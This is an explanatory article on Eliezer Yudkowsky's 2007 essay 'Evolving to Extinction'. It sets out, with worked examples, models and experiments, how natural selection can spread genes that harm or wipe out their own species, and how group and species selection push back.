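# "Evolving to Extinction": why competitive selection need not serve the species

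## What the 2007 post argues, and the biology behind it

*Evolving to Extinction* is a short essay on evolutionary biology by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. He published it on 16 November 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. The essay disputes the common belief that evolution works for the good of the species. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection makes a gene more common when it leaves more copies than its rivals within the same population, and that nothing in this process protects the population. A gene can therefore spread even when its spread helps drive the species to extinction.

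The essay was one of a run of posts on evolution that Yudkowsky wrote in November 2007. In that month's archive on GreaterWrong (2007), an alternative site for reading the LessWrong forum, where the posts now live, the run begins with *An Alien God* on 2 November. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* follows on the 7th, and *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* comes the day after *Evolving to Extinction*. These two companion posts supply much of the history and mathematics that the essay leaves out. *Evolving to Extinction* is the fifth of twelve pieces in *The Simple Math of Evolution* on Read the Sequences, a website that carries Yudkowsky's collected essays.

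### The good of the species

The belief that Yudkowsky attacks was common among biologists for much of the twentieth century. In the first half of the century, according to Gardner (2020) in *Price's equation made clear*, biologists commonly explained a trait by its usefulness to the species. They often assumed that whatever helped an individual must help its group, and so the species. Many went further and thought selection would favour a trait that harmed its bearer as long as the species gained. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz routinely reasoned this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*.

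The best-known defender of the view was the British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards. He proposed in a 1962 book that animals limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their food. Yudkowsky raises the obvious objection in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007). If some foxes refrain from having cubs, the rabbits they spare also feed the foxes that keep breeding. Those foxes leave more cubs, so restraint dies out.

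The American biologist George Williams turned the profession against such explanations with *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). Williams and the British biologist John Maynard Smith, who had written against the idea two years earlier, held that selection between groups was possible but weak. Much apparent restraint also has a simpler explanation. For example, a bird that lays four large eggs when it could have laid eight small ones may raise more surviving chicks that way. Biologists changed their minds abruptly, and some young zoologists had come to doubt such explanations independently of Williams. Geoff Parker, who was working on dung flies at Bristol in the 1960s, recalls in *How Soon Hath Time…* his "initial horror" when a fellow student showed him Wynne-Edwards's book, because it offered a justification for the shorthand "advantage to the species", which he had come to distrust.

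### What selection counts

Three terms are needed to explain why the older view fails. An allele is one of the alternative versions of a gene that can sit at the same place on a chromosome. An allele reaches fixation when it has replaced all its alternatives in a population. Relative fitness is the number of copies a type leaves divided by the population average, so a type with a relative fitness of 1.03 leaves 3% more copies than average.

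An individual keeps the genes it began with, and in a sexual species its particular combination of genes never occurs again, but the frequency of each allele can change over generations. Yudkowsky illustrates natural selection with a gene that rises from 0.00001% of the gene pool to 99%. Complex organs depend on genes spreading in this way, because a new gene that works only in combination with others cannot help until those others are already common. This spread is slow and uncertain. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky writes that a new allele with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of reaching fixation and, if it does, takes about 768 generations to spread.

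Relative fitness is a ratio that does not depend on the size of the population. Suppose that carriers of an allele leave 0.99 surviving offspring each and everyone else leaves 0.90. The carriers do better than average, so the allele spreads even though the population shrinks every generation. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher made the same point about his own theory in the 1958 edition of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, where he wrote that natural selection among individuals affords "no corresponding explanation" for properties that serve the species without helping the individual (quoted in Asher, 2025, *Ronald Fisher and group selection*).

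### Sons and daughters

Yudkowsky's main example is the ratio of males to females. One male can father the young of many females, so a species would grow faster if it produced few males. Yet males and females are about equally common even in species whose males do nothing for their offspring after mating.

Take two groups on opposite sides of a mountain, with equally many mothers in each. Every mother in group A bears two sons and two daughters. Every mother in group B bears one son and three daughters. If all the children survive and all the females find mates, the number of daughters alone sets the size of the next generation. For each founding mother the groups then produce:

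| | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Group B | 4 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 9 × 4 = 36 |
| Lead of group B | none | 50% | 125% |

These figures come from the post, and the lead grows by 50% with each further generation. If selection favored what benefits the group, B's way of breeding should win.

Now look at a single mother inside group B. Every child has one father and one mother, so all the males together have exactly as many children as all the females together. In B there are three females to each male. A daughter has 4 children and a son, on average, has 12. A mother who bears *s* sons and 4 − *s* daughters can therefore expect

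12*s* + 4(4 − *s*) = 16 + 8*s*

grandchildren. An ordinary B mother, with one son, gets 24. (The table shows 12 because it counts each grandchild once, whereas here both of its grandmothers count it.) A mother with daughters only gets 16. A mother with four sons gets 48, twice the ordinary number, and no other mix does as well.

Her gain doesn't help the group. She has supplied no daughters where her neighbours each supplied three, so the next generation has 12 fewer children than it would have had, though her share of it is larger. Her sons inherit and pass on whatever alleles inclined her to bear sons, and those alleles spread. As males become more common, each fathers fewer young, and the advantage disappears when the sexes are equal in number. By then group B grows no faster than group A. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a species whose sex ratio has been magically set to the best value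 for its survival. Selection would quickly return the ratio to the one that suits individual parents.

Textbooks usually credit the argument to Fisher's 1930 book, but *The rarer-sex effect* (Gardner, 2023) shows that it is older. Charles Darwin gave a version in 1871, in the first edition of *The Descent of Man*. His version worked only for monogamous species, and part of it relied on the good of the species. Darwin worried that correcting the sex ratio might overfill the habitat, and suggested that individuals would then reduce their own fertility to keep the species going. He dropped the passage from later editions, calling the problem "so intricate that it is safer to leave its solution for the future". Karl Düsing, a doctoral student at Jena, supplied the missing arithmetic in 1883–84 by counting grandchildren. If there are *x* females, *nx* males and *z* offspring, a female has *z*/*x*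 offspring on average and a male only *z*/*nx*.

In 1908 the Italian statistician Corrado Gini noticed that the reasoning tacitly assumes that sons and daughters both pass on the alleles that influence the sex ratio. An allele passed on by only one sex does best when all the offspring belong to that sex, however skewed the population's sex ratio becomes. Some segregation distorters, stretches of DNA that get into more than half of the sperm or eggs, benefit from this exception. John Austin Cobb, a solicitor with no university post, reached roughly the modern form of the argument in a 1914 paper that hardly anyone has cited since. Fisher almost certainly knew the paper. He added a mathematical account of reproductive value, meaning an individual's expected share in the ancestry of later generations.

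Fisher also added the rule that selection equalises the total resources parents put into sons and into daughters, which need not mean equal numbers. Yudkowsky states this correction himself. Suppose a son takes half the resources to raise that a daughter does. If the sexes were equally common, a parent could raise two sons in place of each daughter, and each son would have as many children on average as a daughter would. Sons would therefore become more common until there were two males to every female. At that point a son would have half as many children as a daughter on average, so parents would gain nothing by switching. Cobb had already used a difference in resources to explain why about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. More boys died in childhood, so the average son used less of his parents' resources.

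Even equal investment in sons and daughters is a special case, because it requires a little extra investment to bring the same return in either sex. Gardner considers a more general case, in which a son's reproductive success rises with the power *a* of what his mother invests in sons, and a daughter's with the power *b* of what she invests in daughters. With ordinary inheritance from both parents, the stable share of investment in sons is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is one half when the two powers match. If *a* is ½ and *b* is 1, doubling the investment in sons raises their success by only about 41%, and the stable share falls to a third. Unequal investment in a bird or mammal species is therefore not proof that selection is working for the group.

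Yudkowsky says that a glance at a maternity ward, with its roughly equal numbers of boys and girls, shows that individual selection overwhelmingly outweighs group selection in *Homo sapiens*. This is a rather large claim, and he admits that it also depends on the resources a hunter-gatherer family needed to raise sons and daughters, which he only guesses were similar. If he is right, the inference is fair for this trait. The example doesn't show a species evolving to extinction, as the essay's title suggests, since most animal species have as many males as females and survive, though they grow more slowly than they might. It does show that selection can move a population steadily away from the state that would serve it best.

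### The Frodo gene

To address extinction directly, Yudkowsky imagines a "Frodo gene", named after the hobbit in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes on a ruinous errand to save his world. A bearer of this gene gives up its own life to save the entire species from some catastrophe. The gene becomes rarer despite its benefit to the species.

The reason is easiest to see in an equation that George Price, an American chemist who turned to evolutionary theory in London, published in 1970. In its simplest form it reads

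Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*).

Here *z* is any characteristic, Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next, and *w* is relative fitness. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, so a characteristic becomes more common to the extent that its bearers leave more offspring than average. The full equation has a second term for systematic differences between parents and offspring, which is zero when offspring inherit the characteristic unchanged. As Gardner stresses, Price's equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself. It follows from the definitions, one of which sets the average of *w* to one.

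For the Frodo gene, let *z* be 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else, so that the average of *z* is the gene's frequency, *p*. Suppose the rescue multiplies everybody's expected offspring by some factor *k*, as large as one likes, and that a fraction *c* of the carriers die in achieving it. Carriers then leave *k*(1 − *c*) offspring on average, and non-carriers leave *k*. The population average is *k*(1 − *pc*). Dividing by that average to get relative fitness cancels *k*, and the covariance comes to

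Δ*p* = −*c* *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *pc*).

The size of the rescue appears nowhere in the answer. All that remains is the cost, with a minus sign in front of it.

Suppose a population of 1,000 has 100 carriers of the gene, and ten of them die to save everyone else. That leaves 90 carriers and 900 others, all with the same prospects, so the share of carriers has fallen from 10% to 9.1%. If the same fraction of carriers dies each time, ten such rescues reduce their share to about 3.7%. Yudkowsky calls a world where such threats keep coming a "Buffy environment", after the television heroine who repeatedly averts the apocalypse. In such a world, the gene becomes rarer until no carriers are left, and the next threat kills everyone.

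How fast the gene declines depends on how many carriers die in each rescue. If one death is enough, the gene falls only from 10% to 9.91% and may last through a great many disasters, though the rescue does nothing to make up the loss. The result also depends on assuming that the rescue benefits all genotypes equally. If it mainly saved the hero's relatives, who are more likely than strangers to carry the gene, the covariance could turn positive. The calculation also covers only one population. Among several isolated populations, those with a Frodo gene might outlast those without it, but only if the rescue did not save the other populations too.

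Yudkowsky writes that no one has ever found a complex adaptation that makes sense only as a means of preserving a species. Fisher said nearly the same in 1958, though Asher notes that he allowed one possible exception, sexual reproduction. Selection does not serve genes as a group any more than it serves species. When two alleles compete for the same place on a chromosome, one becomes more common only as the other becomes less common.

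Yudkowsky's interest extends beyond biology. In *Fake Optimization Criteria* (2007), he explains that natural selection is a rare real case of a process that optimises for a known criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which no human chose. People can therefore compare what they expected from it with what it produced. Wynne-Edwards expected restraint in breeding, but when a biologist later selected laboratory insects for small populations, the result was cannibalism. *Evolving to Extinction* closes with the remark that "Fitness is not always your friend." The general conclusion is that a process can relentlessly optimise something that need not benefit the creatures it acts on, or even help them survive.

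## How selection can destroy a population

An even sex ratio slows a species' growth somewhat, but some genes do far worse damage as they spread. Yudkowsky's examples differ in severity. A gene that makes its carriers father only sons wipes out the population by spreading. A perfect mechanism for copying DNA leaves the species unable to adapt, and a later change of climate kills it, much as the next catastrophe kills a species that has lost its Frodo genes. Transposons, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome, do harm that a species can survive.

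### A gene for sons only

The son-making gene is the strongest support for the essay's thesis, because it can drive a population extinct without any bad luck. In mammals and many insects, females have two X chromosomes and males have an X and a Y. A father passes his Y to his sons and his X to his daughters. Suppose a mutant Y chromosome disables every sperm that carries an X. A male with this mutant Y has only sons, who all inherit it. If he has as many offspring as other males, he passes on twice as many Y chromosomes as they do.

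The pressure that normally evens out the sex ratio can't stop this. When females are scarce, a parent gains by having daughters, but a father never passes his Y to a daughter. The mutant Y competes only with the ordinary Y, and it keeps its twofold advantage however few females remain. Gini had noticed this exception in 1908.

Some invented numbers show how quickly the end can come. Suppose that each mother raises four offspring: two sons and two daughters if she mates with an ordinary male, or four sons if she mates with a carrier. Carriers mate as often as other males, so the ratio of carriers to ordinary males doubles every generation. If there are *F* females now, and a share *p* of the males are carriers, the number of females in the next generation is

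*F*′ = 2*F*(1 − *p*).

A population that starts with 2,400 females, and with one carrier among every 1,000 males, then develops as follows:

| Generation | Carriers among males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2,400 |
| 5 | 3% | 74,000 |
| 10 | 51% | 1,012,000 |
| 12 | 80% | 656,000 |
| 14 | 94% | 56,000 |
| 16 | 98.5% | 380 |
| 17 | 99.2% | 11 |
| 18 | – | fewer than 1 |

The number of females grows until generation 10, when the mutant Y chromosome spreads to more than half of all males. By generation 18, no females are left. Even in generation 17, when about 1,500 males compete for 11 females, the mutant Y is still twice as fit as the ordinary Y.

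The British biologist W. D. Hamilton (1967) worked out this scenario in a paper on unusual sex ratios. He also started with one carrier among 1,000 males, but let each female have only two offspring, so that the population would otherwise have held steady. He expected fewer than one female to remain by the 15th generation. A mutant X chromosome that made males carrying it father only daughters would spread about a third as fast, partly because an X is in males for only about a third of its generations. With this mutant, the population would grow faster at first, as long as the remaining males could fertilise all the females.

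### The mouse in the essay

Yudkowsky presents the son-making gene as real, writing in the essay on Read the Sequences that some mice carry one on the male sex chromosome. This appears to be a mistake. The well-known segregation distorter in mice, the t-haplotype, lies on chromosome 17, an ordinary chromosome that males and females both carry in two copies, so a bias toward sons would not help it spread.

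A male mouse with one copy of the t-haplotype makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it, yet more than 90% of his young inherit it, as Arora and Dumont explain in *Meiotic Drive in House Mice* (2022). Females with one copy pass it on to only half their young. In males, the t-haplotype codes for proteins that spread to all the developing sperm and impair their swimming. It also codes for an antidote that stays inside the sperm carrying the t-haplotype. It can't easily take over, because mice with two copies usually die as embryos, and those that survive are infertile. The more common it becomes, the more often a mouse inherits two copies. Both the t-haplotype and the mice have survived in this way for more than half a million years.

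Mice have a conflict between the sex chromosomes. The experiments in *A Genetic Basis for a Postmeiotic X Versus Y Chromosome Intragenomic Conflict* reduced the activity of a family of genes on the X chromosome, of a related family on the Y, or of both. They showed that the X-linked genes bias the sex ratio towards daughters and the Y-linked genes towards sons. However, ordinary mice often show no sign of this, and an excess of one sex is much less extreme than all-male litters.

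Yudkowsky probably confused the t-haplotype with Hamilton's scenario. He mentions speculation that group selection keeps the mouse gene rare, which is an old idea about the t-haplotype. The error doesn't affect the essay's logic, but it leaves the essay without a real example of a gene that could drive a species extinct on its own. Hamilton knew of one possible case, in the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, where crosses between certain strains produced males whose offspring were mostly, and sometimes entirely, sons.

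### Perfect copying and parasitic DNA

In the copying example, a sexual species acquires a set of genes that copies DNA without error. Most mutations do harm, so carriers of these genes have healthier descendants than their neighbours. When a useful mutation arises in a neighbour, the carriers' descendants can still acquire it by interbreeding. Perfect copying therefore spreads until every animal in the species has it. After that no new mutations arise, so the species can't adapt when an ice age comes ten thousand years later.

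The argument depends on sex, because in an asexual species a useful mutation stays in the line where it arose, so a line that never mutated could eventually lose to one that did. It also assumes that perfect copying takes no extra time or energy, whereas real cells spend both on checking their DNA, and no known organism does so perfectly. Even in Yudkowsky's version, the species could reshuffle the alleles it had, which might be enough to survive a mild ice age. The example fairly illustrates how selection can discard something that would be useful later, but it is a weaker case of evolving *to* extinction than Hamilton's because the weather kills the species.

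Transposons are extremely common. Yudkowsky writes that they make up about half of the maize genome, though Patrick Schnable and colleagues, who sequenced it in 2009, put the share nearer 85%. Yudkowsky also says the human genome contains between 300,000 and a million copies of the Alu sequence, a transposon of about 300 DNA letters. Another of his examples is the P elements of the fruit fly *Drosophila*, which seem to have first appeared there in the middle of the twentieth century and reached every population of the species within 50 years. A transposon that adds copies of itself to a genome gets into more of the offspring, so it can spread without helping its host, and even though its insertions cause mutations, most of them harmful. But maize and humans have carried their transposons for a very long time, and the harm limits the spread, because a transposon that badly damages its host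 dies with it.

### Evolutionary suicide

Biologists use the term evolutionary suicide for selection that drives a viable population to extinction. They have studied it mostly in mathematical models. Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams published two of the earliest in 1994. In one, animals that forage less are safer from predators. Selection favours increasingly timid animals, until the population eats too little to replace its losses.

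The Helsinki mathematician Mats Gyllenberg has described the general pattern. It requires a population with a threshold size, above which it grows or holds steady and below which it dwindles to nothing, perhaps because animals can no longer find mates. Suppose that a heritable trait affects how well the population does, and a rare mutant appears with slightly more of that trait. If the mutant's numbers grow under the conditions that the existing population creates, it can take over, and the next mutant can then do the same. Each takeover may leave the population smaller and closer to its threshold. When the population's size and the threshold meet, the population can no longer sustain itself at any size, and its numbers fall abruptly to zero from a fairly high level.

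A population whose normal size shrinks smoothly towards zero can't die out this way. When very few individuals are left, they hardly affect their surroundings, so a mutant that spreads among them must also be able to live in an almost empty habitat. Selection stops before it produces a type that couldn't survive there. This restriction doesn't apply to Hamilton's mutant Y, because it turns a healthy lineage into a doomed one in a single step.

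Evolutionary suicide looks like a problem of selfishness, in which each individual gains at the expense of the rest. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, showed that it can also happen when selection steadily maximises a fixed quantity. One of their models has a species of consumer that lives on another species, which itself dies out if it becomes too rare. The growth rate of a mutant consumer is

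*r* = *e s*′ *N* − *m* − *c C*.

Here *s*′ is how intensively the mutant harvests, *N* is the average density of the food species, and *e* is the efficiency with which consumers turn food into young. Consumers die at a basic rate *m* plus *cC*, which depends on the number of competitors. Harvesting more always raises *r*, so selection always favours it. In the paper's example with strong direct competition between consumers, harvesting intensity rises to about 4.28, and then both species go extinct.

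Setting *c* to zero removes the direct competition. The existing consumers harvest with intensity *s*, and their numbers are steady on average, so *e s N* = *m*. Substituting this into the equation gives a mutant growth rate of *m*(*s*′/*s* − 1), which is positive exactly when *s*′ exceeds *s*. Selection now maximises *s*, favouring whichever consumer can live on the least food. Both species still die out, this time at an intensity of about 0.224, although one would expect such a consumer to be the hardest to kill. Before that point their numbers begin to swing, and the swings grow until the food species can't recover from a low.

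An even simpler model has no food species. If the population is *x* in one generation, it is *s x*²*e*^(−*x*) in the next. The square reflects the difficulty of finding a mate when animals are scarce, and the exponential reflects crowding. A type with a higher *s* outbreeds one with a lower *s* by the same ratio at every density, so it always wins. As *s* rises, the population fluctuates more wildly, and once *s* passes about 19.6, the population goes extinct. At that value the population can reach about 10.6 units, and crowding then cuts the next generation to about 0.054, the threshold below which it cannot recover. With a slightly higher *s*, the peak is higher and the crash takes the population below that threshold.

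These results strengthen Yudkowsky's case, since the winners in the last model simply breed better and don't cheat others. They also suggest that the danger is harder to spot, because a manager would see larger fluctuations in the population rather than a steady decline. But these models assume that harvesting and fertility can increase without any drawback. Parvinen and Dieckmann point out that if either trait had a drawback, its evolution could stop before the population reached the edge of extinction.

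### Populations that died in the laboratory

Hamilton suggested that releasing a few males with his mutant Y chromosome, who would father only sons, might exterminate a pest. Ten years later Lyttle (1977), in *Experimental population genetics of meiotic drive systems*, tried this on caged fruit flies. He imitated a mutant Y by coupling the Y chromosome to another chromosome that carried a known distorter, and the resulting males had only sons. He then let them compete with ordinary flies. The populations generally died out within about seven generations for lack of females.

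The altered males had two to four times the fitness of ordinary ones, regardless of how common they were at the start. Hamilton's argument depends on a constant advantage like this. The method worked less well on flies from wild stocks, some of which already carried genes that suppress the distorter.

As *Evolutionary decay and the prospects for long-term disease intervention* explains, the appeal for pest control is that a few released insects could start a spread that needs no further human effort. Genetic engineers have since built much more effective tools. A gene drive is an engineered stretch of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all offspring inherit it. In 2018 Kyros Kyrou and colleagues at Imperial College London reported a drive that disrupts the gene *doublesex* in the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*. Females with two copies of the drive are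 sterile. In two cages the drive reached every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, egg production fell as it spread, and both populations collapsed. In 2020 Alekos Simoni and colleagues came closer to Hamilton's scenario by combining a *doublesex* drive with an enzyme that cuts up the X chromosome in developing sperm. Starting from 2.5% of the gene pool, this drive produced all-male cages in 10 to 14 generations, and these populations also died out.

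In 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer published the best-known experiment on how selection can destroy a population of bacteria. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, its cells exchange chemical signals and gather into mounds, where some become hardy spores. Some strains fail to make the signals. Alone they form few spores or none, but among normal cells they use their neighbours' signals and form more than their share. According to *MyxoEE-2*, the laboratory's page on the experiment, the researchers mixed each of three such cheaters with a normal strain, at 1% cheater to 99% normal. They then put the mixtures through five cycles, each consisting of growth in broth followed by five days of starvation.

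Some cheaters persisted alongside the normal cells, because cheaters gain less when there are fewer cells to exploit. In other cases the cheaters became so common that the population crashed, and a crash could eliminate the cheaters while normal cells survived. One cheater mutated into a new cooperator, which the researchers named Phoenix. It resisted cheating by its parent strain and displaced the original cooperator. Later work has produced similar crashes, and *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* mentions that some ended in extinction. The bacteria show that selection can wreck a population without any engineering, but they are less reliable evidence that it destroys the whole population.

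All these populations lived in closed containers, so no newcomers could refill a cage after a crash, and researchers chose which types to mix. The experiments show that the mechanism works in living organisms, but they provide little evidence of how often it drives wild species extinct.

### Extinctions in nature

The evidence from the wild is poor. Natural distorters are perhaps the best place to look, because theory makes a sharp prediction about them. In the North American fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, males with a certain X chromosome father almost only daughters. If nothing held it back, this chromosome should take over and eventually leave too few males. *Ancient gene drives* reports that the chromosome reaches a frequency of about 30% near the border between the United States and Mexico and becomes rarer northwards until it disappears in Canada. The pattern within the United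 States has apparently been stable for at least 80 years, and the fly remains extremely common. Something holds the chromosome in check, but it doesn't seem to be suppressor genes.

Other candidates involve traits that help individuals but may make their species more likely to die out. *Approaches to Macroevolution* mentions large body size in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals. Even if selection for such a trait raises the risk of extinction, selection may not be what causes the extinction. A large mammal may die out because its habitat shrinks, with its size only adding to the risk.

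Parvinen and Dieckmann think that evolutionary suicide may be rather common. Fossils record an enormous number of extinctions, but seldom preserve enough to show whether selection or something else caused them. Hamilton's son-making mutation would be especially hard to observe, because it could wipe out a population in a couple of dozen generations. He thought this might be why biologists had found so few examples. That is plausible, but examples would be just as scarce if such mutations almost never arose. Yudkowsky doesn't know whether anyone has observed a disease evolving to extinction by killing its hosts too fast to spread, but he guesses that it has happened many times.

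Cancer is a familiar natural example of a population, in this case of cells, evolving to extinction. Cancer cells multiply faster than the normal cells around them and take more of the body's resources. When the body dies, they die with it.

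## Whether selection between groups and species prevents it

Commenters on *Evolving to Extinction* offered several reasons why most species have not obviously destroyed themselves. A longer dispute followed on LessWrong in 2010, when a study of nightshade plants seemed to show that selection among species can preserve a trait that selection within them destroys.

### What readers objected

One reader thought that if a gene for having only sons made females scarce, a mutation that restored daughters would spread and bring the sexes back into balance. Another reader answered that the mice could just as easily die out before such a mutation appeared.

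The objection is partly right, because genes on the ordinary chromosomes benefit from daughters even though the mutant Y chromosome does not. In generation 17 of the invented population, a daughter has four offspring on average and a son about 0.03, so a suppressor gene would have an enormous advantage if one existed. Females in that population bear about 19 million young before the last of them dies. If a suppressor arises by mutation once in a million births, it should appear about 19 times. If it arises once in a hundred million, it has only about a one in six chance of appearing at all, and most new mutations vanish by chance even when they are useful. Large populations are safer, and so are those that already carry suppressors, as some of the wild flies in Lyttle's experiments did.

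A second reader asked why the mice weren't a case of group selection, in which groups within a species survive or reproduce at different rates. If the gene wipes out one local population, mice from elsewhere resettle the empty ground, and the gene stays rare because the populations that carry it keep dying out. Yudkowsky had allowed for this. In the essay on Read the Sequences, he adds that if mice learned to fly and migrated for the winter, they would probably form a single breeding population, and the gene would then wipe them all out. The American geneticist Richard Lewontin had proposed a similar explanation for the real mouse distorter, the t-haplotype, in 1962. House mice breed in small groups, where the t-haplotype can by chance become so common that every male is sterile. This protection works only if whole populations die out and others remain that the gene hasn't reached.

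A third reader was more hopeful, arguing that cells form bodies and people form societies, and that each larger unit tends to restrain whatever would destroy it from inside. The reader conceded that a higher level might not emerge, and worried that its restraints might be bad for the individuals under them. Such restraints certainly exist, but it is hard to explain where they come from, since selection within a group usually works against them.

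### Why selection within groups usually wins

Group selection works in theory. In a simple example, two groups have 100 animals each, one with 80 altruists and the other with 20. Each animal leaves one surviving offspring plus a bonus equal to the fraction of altruists in its group, but altruists leave 0.2 fewer.

| | Altruists' offspring | Others' offspring | Altruists' new share |
|---|---|---|---|
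| Group with 80 altruists | 80 × 1.6 = 128 | 20 × 1.8 = 36 | 78% |
| Group with 20 altruists | 20 × 1.0 = 20 | 80 × 1.2 = 96 | 17% |
| Both together | 148 | 132 | 53% |

Altruists become a smaller share of each group, but their overall share rises from 50% to 53% because the group with more of them grows faster. If the same 100 altruists were divided evenly between the groups, their share would fall to 46%.

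*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* gives the general condition for altruism to spread:

C/B < F_ST.

C is the cost to the altruist and B is the benefit it provides. F_ST measures how much the groups differ genetically, from 0 when all groups have the same mix to 1 when each group is uniform. In the example, C/B is 0.2, which is below the F_ST of 0.36, so altruism becomes more common.

Migration lowers F_ST quickly. A standard approximation is F_ST = 1/(1 + 4M), where M is the number of migrants each group receives per generation. One migrant per generation lowers F_ST to 0.2. Five lower it to below 0.05, and the benefit must then be more than 20 times the cost.

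Even without migration, the altruists' gain in the example is temporary. Their share keeps falling within each group, and if the groups persist, selfish animals end up dominating both. Altruism can last only if groups die out, or break up and form again with different mixes, before selfish animals take over. But individuals are born and die many times within the life of a typical group, so selection among individuals has many more chances to act.

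The anthropologists Henry Harpending and Alan Rogers simulated selection within and between groups, and Yudkowsky reports their figures. In the starting case, altruism lowers an animal's fitness by 3%, and a group of pure altruists is twice as fit as a group of purely selfish animals. Each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace 20% of the animals that die. Altruists and selfish animals then coexist. If the groups have 50 members, or altruism lowers fitness by 6%, selfishness takes over completely. If the benefit to the group is halved, selfishness takes over completely or nearly so. When altruism lowers fitness by more than 10%, it can spread only if groups have about five members.

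Groups in this model never go extinct, but they still compete, because some send out more migrants than others. A commenter on LessWrong rightly made this point in reply to a critic who had called the lack of extinction a fatal flaw. The critic had a better point about benefits that depend on near-unanimity. A Greek phalanx is formidable if every soldier holds the line, but may be nearly useless if only 99% do. A simulation in which each altruist adds the same amount of help could misjudge such cases. However, these benefits are also easy to spoil, since one deserter in a hundred can be enough.

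How often the favourable conditions occur in nature is a separate question. The evolutionary biologist Coyne (2000) argued against a theory in which adaptations arise in particular populations and then spread to the whole species, holding that ordinary selection within populations can explain most adaptations. Yudkowsky took a similar view in 2007. He accepted in a comment that group selection can happen in principle and that an experimenter can produce it in a laboratory. But he doubted that it is often strong and persistent enough to build complex adaptations that put individuals at a serious disadvantage, unless something also punishes cheats or keeps the group's members genetically alike.

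Michael Wade, an American biologist, produced selection between groups in the laboratory in the 1970s. He kept many small populations of flour beetles. In one series he founded each new round of populations from those with the fewest adults, in a second from those with the most, and in a control series he didn't choose among populations. The selected populations responded within three or four rounds. In the control series, selection among individuals cut the average population from more than 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds.

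Group selection worked when Wade made it strong enough, but it didn't produce the restraint in breeding that Wynne-Edwards had imagined. According to Yudkowsky, adults in the populations selected for small size ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Cannibalism keeps a population small just as well as restraint does, and it also feeds the cannibal. Even strong group selection favours the easiest way for a group to meet the criterion for selection, which may be unpleasant for the group's members.

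### Viruses and bodies

Viruses meet the conditions for group selection much better than foxes or mice. All the virus particles in one host form a group, often descended from only a few founders, and the group ends within days or weeks when the host recovers or dies. The strain that copies itself fastest outcompetes the others inside a host, but it can infect fewer new hosts if it kills too quickly. A strain that infects three new hosts a day but kills in two days causes six infections, whereas one that infects a single host a day for ten days causes ten.

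In 1950, Australia released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, somewhat milder strains had largely replaced it, because rabbits that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. The successful strains still killed most of their hosts, so selection between hosts moderated the virus without making it harmless. Yudkowsky calls virulence a good real example of group selection.

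Bodies are the greatest success of selection on a larger unit. The trillions of cells in a human body all descend from one fertilised egg and begin with the same genes. A cancer normally dies with its body, so it passes nothing on to the next generation. Selection among bodies has also produced what Yudkowsky calls "powerful internal mechanisms to outlaw evolution", including genes that stop damaged cells from dividing or make them kill themselves. Elephants have far more cells in which a cancer could start than humans do, and they carry about 20 copies of one such gene, *TP53*, while humans have one.

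The body's defenses against cancer are weakest in old age, when most animals have already reproduced and selection has little effect. They can also fail when a cancer spreads from one animal to another. Tasmanian devils transmit a facial cancer by biting one another, and it has killed most of the devils in many areas.

Bodies give some support to the idea that selection at higher levels of organisation can restrain selection at lower ones. But that restraint evolved through selection among an immense number of bodies over hundreds of millions of years, and the process could continue when some of them failed. A species threatened by one of its own genes has no such supply of spare copies. It benefits from policing that evolved earlier only if that policing happens to work against the new gene.

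### Self-fertilisation in the nightshades

Species should be better units of selection than groups within a species, because migrants rarely carry genes from one species into another. Species selection is selection through heritable differences in how often species split and die out. The best-known evidence for it comes from the nightshades, a family of about 3,000 plant species that includes tomatoes, potatoes and tobacco.

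Many nightshades are self-incompatible, which means that a plant rejects its own pollen. A self-compatible mutant, which accepts its own pollen, can have a large advantage. For each seed it produces, an ordinary plant passes on two copies of a gene on average, one through the seed and one through pollen that fertilises another plant. A mutant that fertilises all its own seeds passes on two copies through each seed, and can still pass on a third by fertilising its neighbours. It can also reproduce when it grows alone. But inbred seeds are often weaker. If they survive *v* times as well as others, the mutant passes on 2*v* + 1 copies where the ordinary plant passes on 2, so it gains whenever *v* is more than one half.

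According to the 2025 paper *Decay of self-incompatibility within a lifespan in Physalis acutifolia (Solanaceae)*, the nightshade family has lost self-incompatibility more than 60 times, and over half its species are now self-compatible. There is no good evidence that any nightshade has regained it. Distantly related species still share closely related versions of the gene that controls pollen rejection, which suggests that they inherited one ancient system. If self-incompatibility is lost but never regained, it should eventually disappear unless something offsets the losses.

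Emma Goldberg and colleagues proposed in 2010 that species selection keeps self-compatible plants, which can fertilise themselves, from replacing self-incompatible ones. They analysed 356 nightshade species with a statistical model that estimates, from a family tree and the traits of living species, how often each type of lineage splits and dies out. Self-compatible lineages split more often than self-incompatible ones, but they also died out more often, and the difference in extinction rates was larger. The usual explanation is that selfing reduces genetic diversity, which leaves a species less able to adapt.

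Some simple algebra shows when this is enough. Let r_I be the rate at which self-incompatible species split minus the rate at which they die out, and let r_C be the same difference for self-compatible species. Let *q* be the rate at which self-incompatible species become self-compatible. If *p* is the share of species that are self-incompatible, it changes at the rate

*p*[(1 − *p*)(r_I − r_C) − *q*].

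When self-incompatible species are very rare, *p* is close to zero, and their share grows only if

r_I > r_C + *q*.

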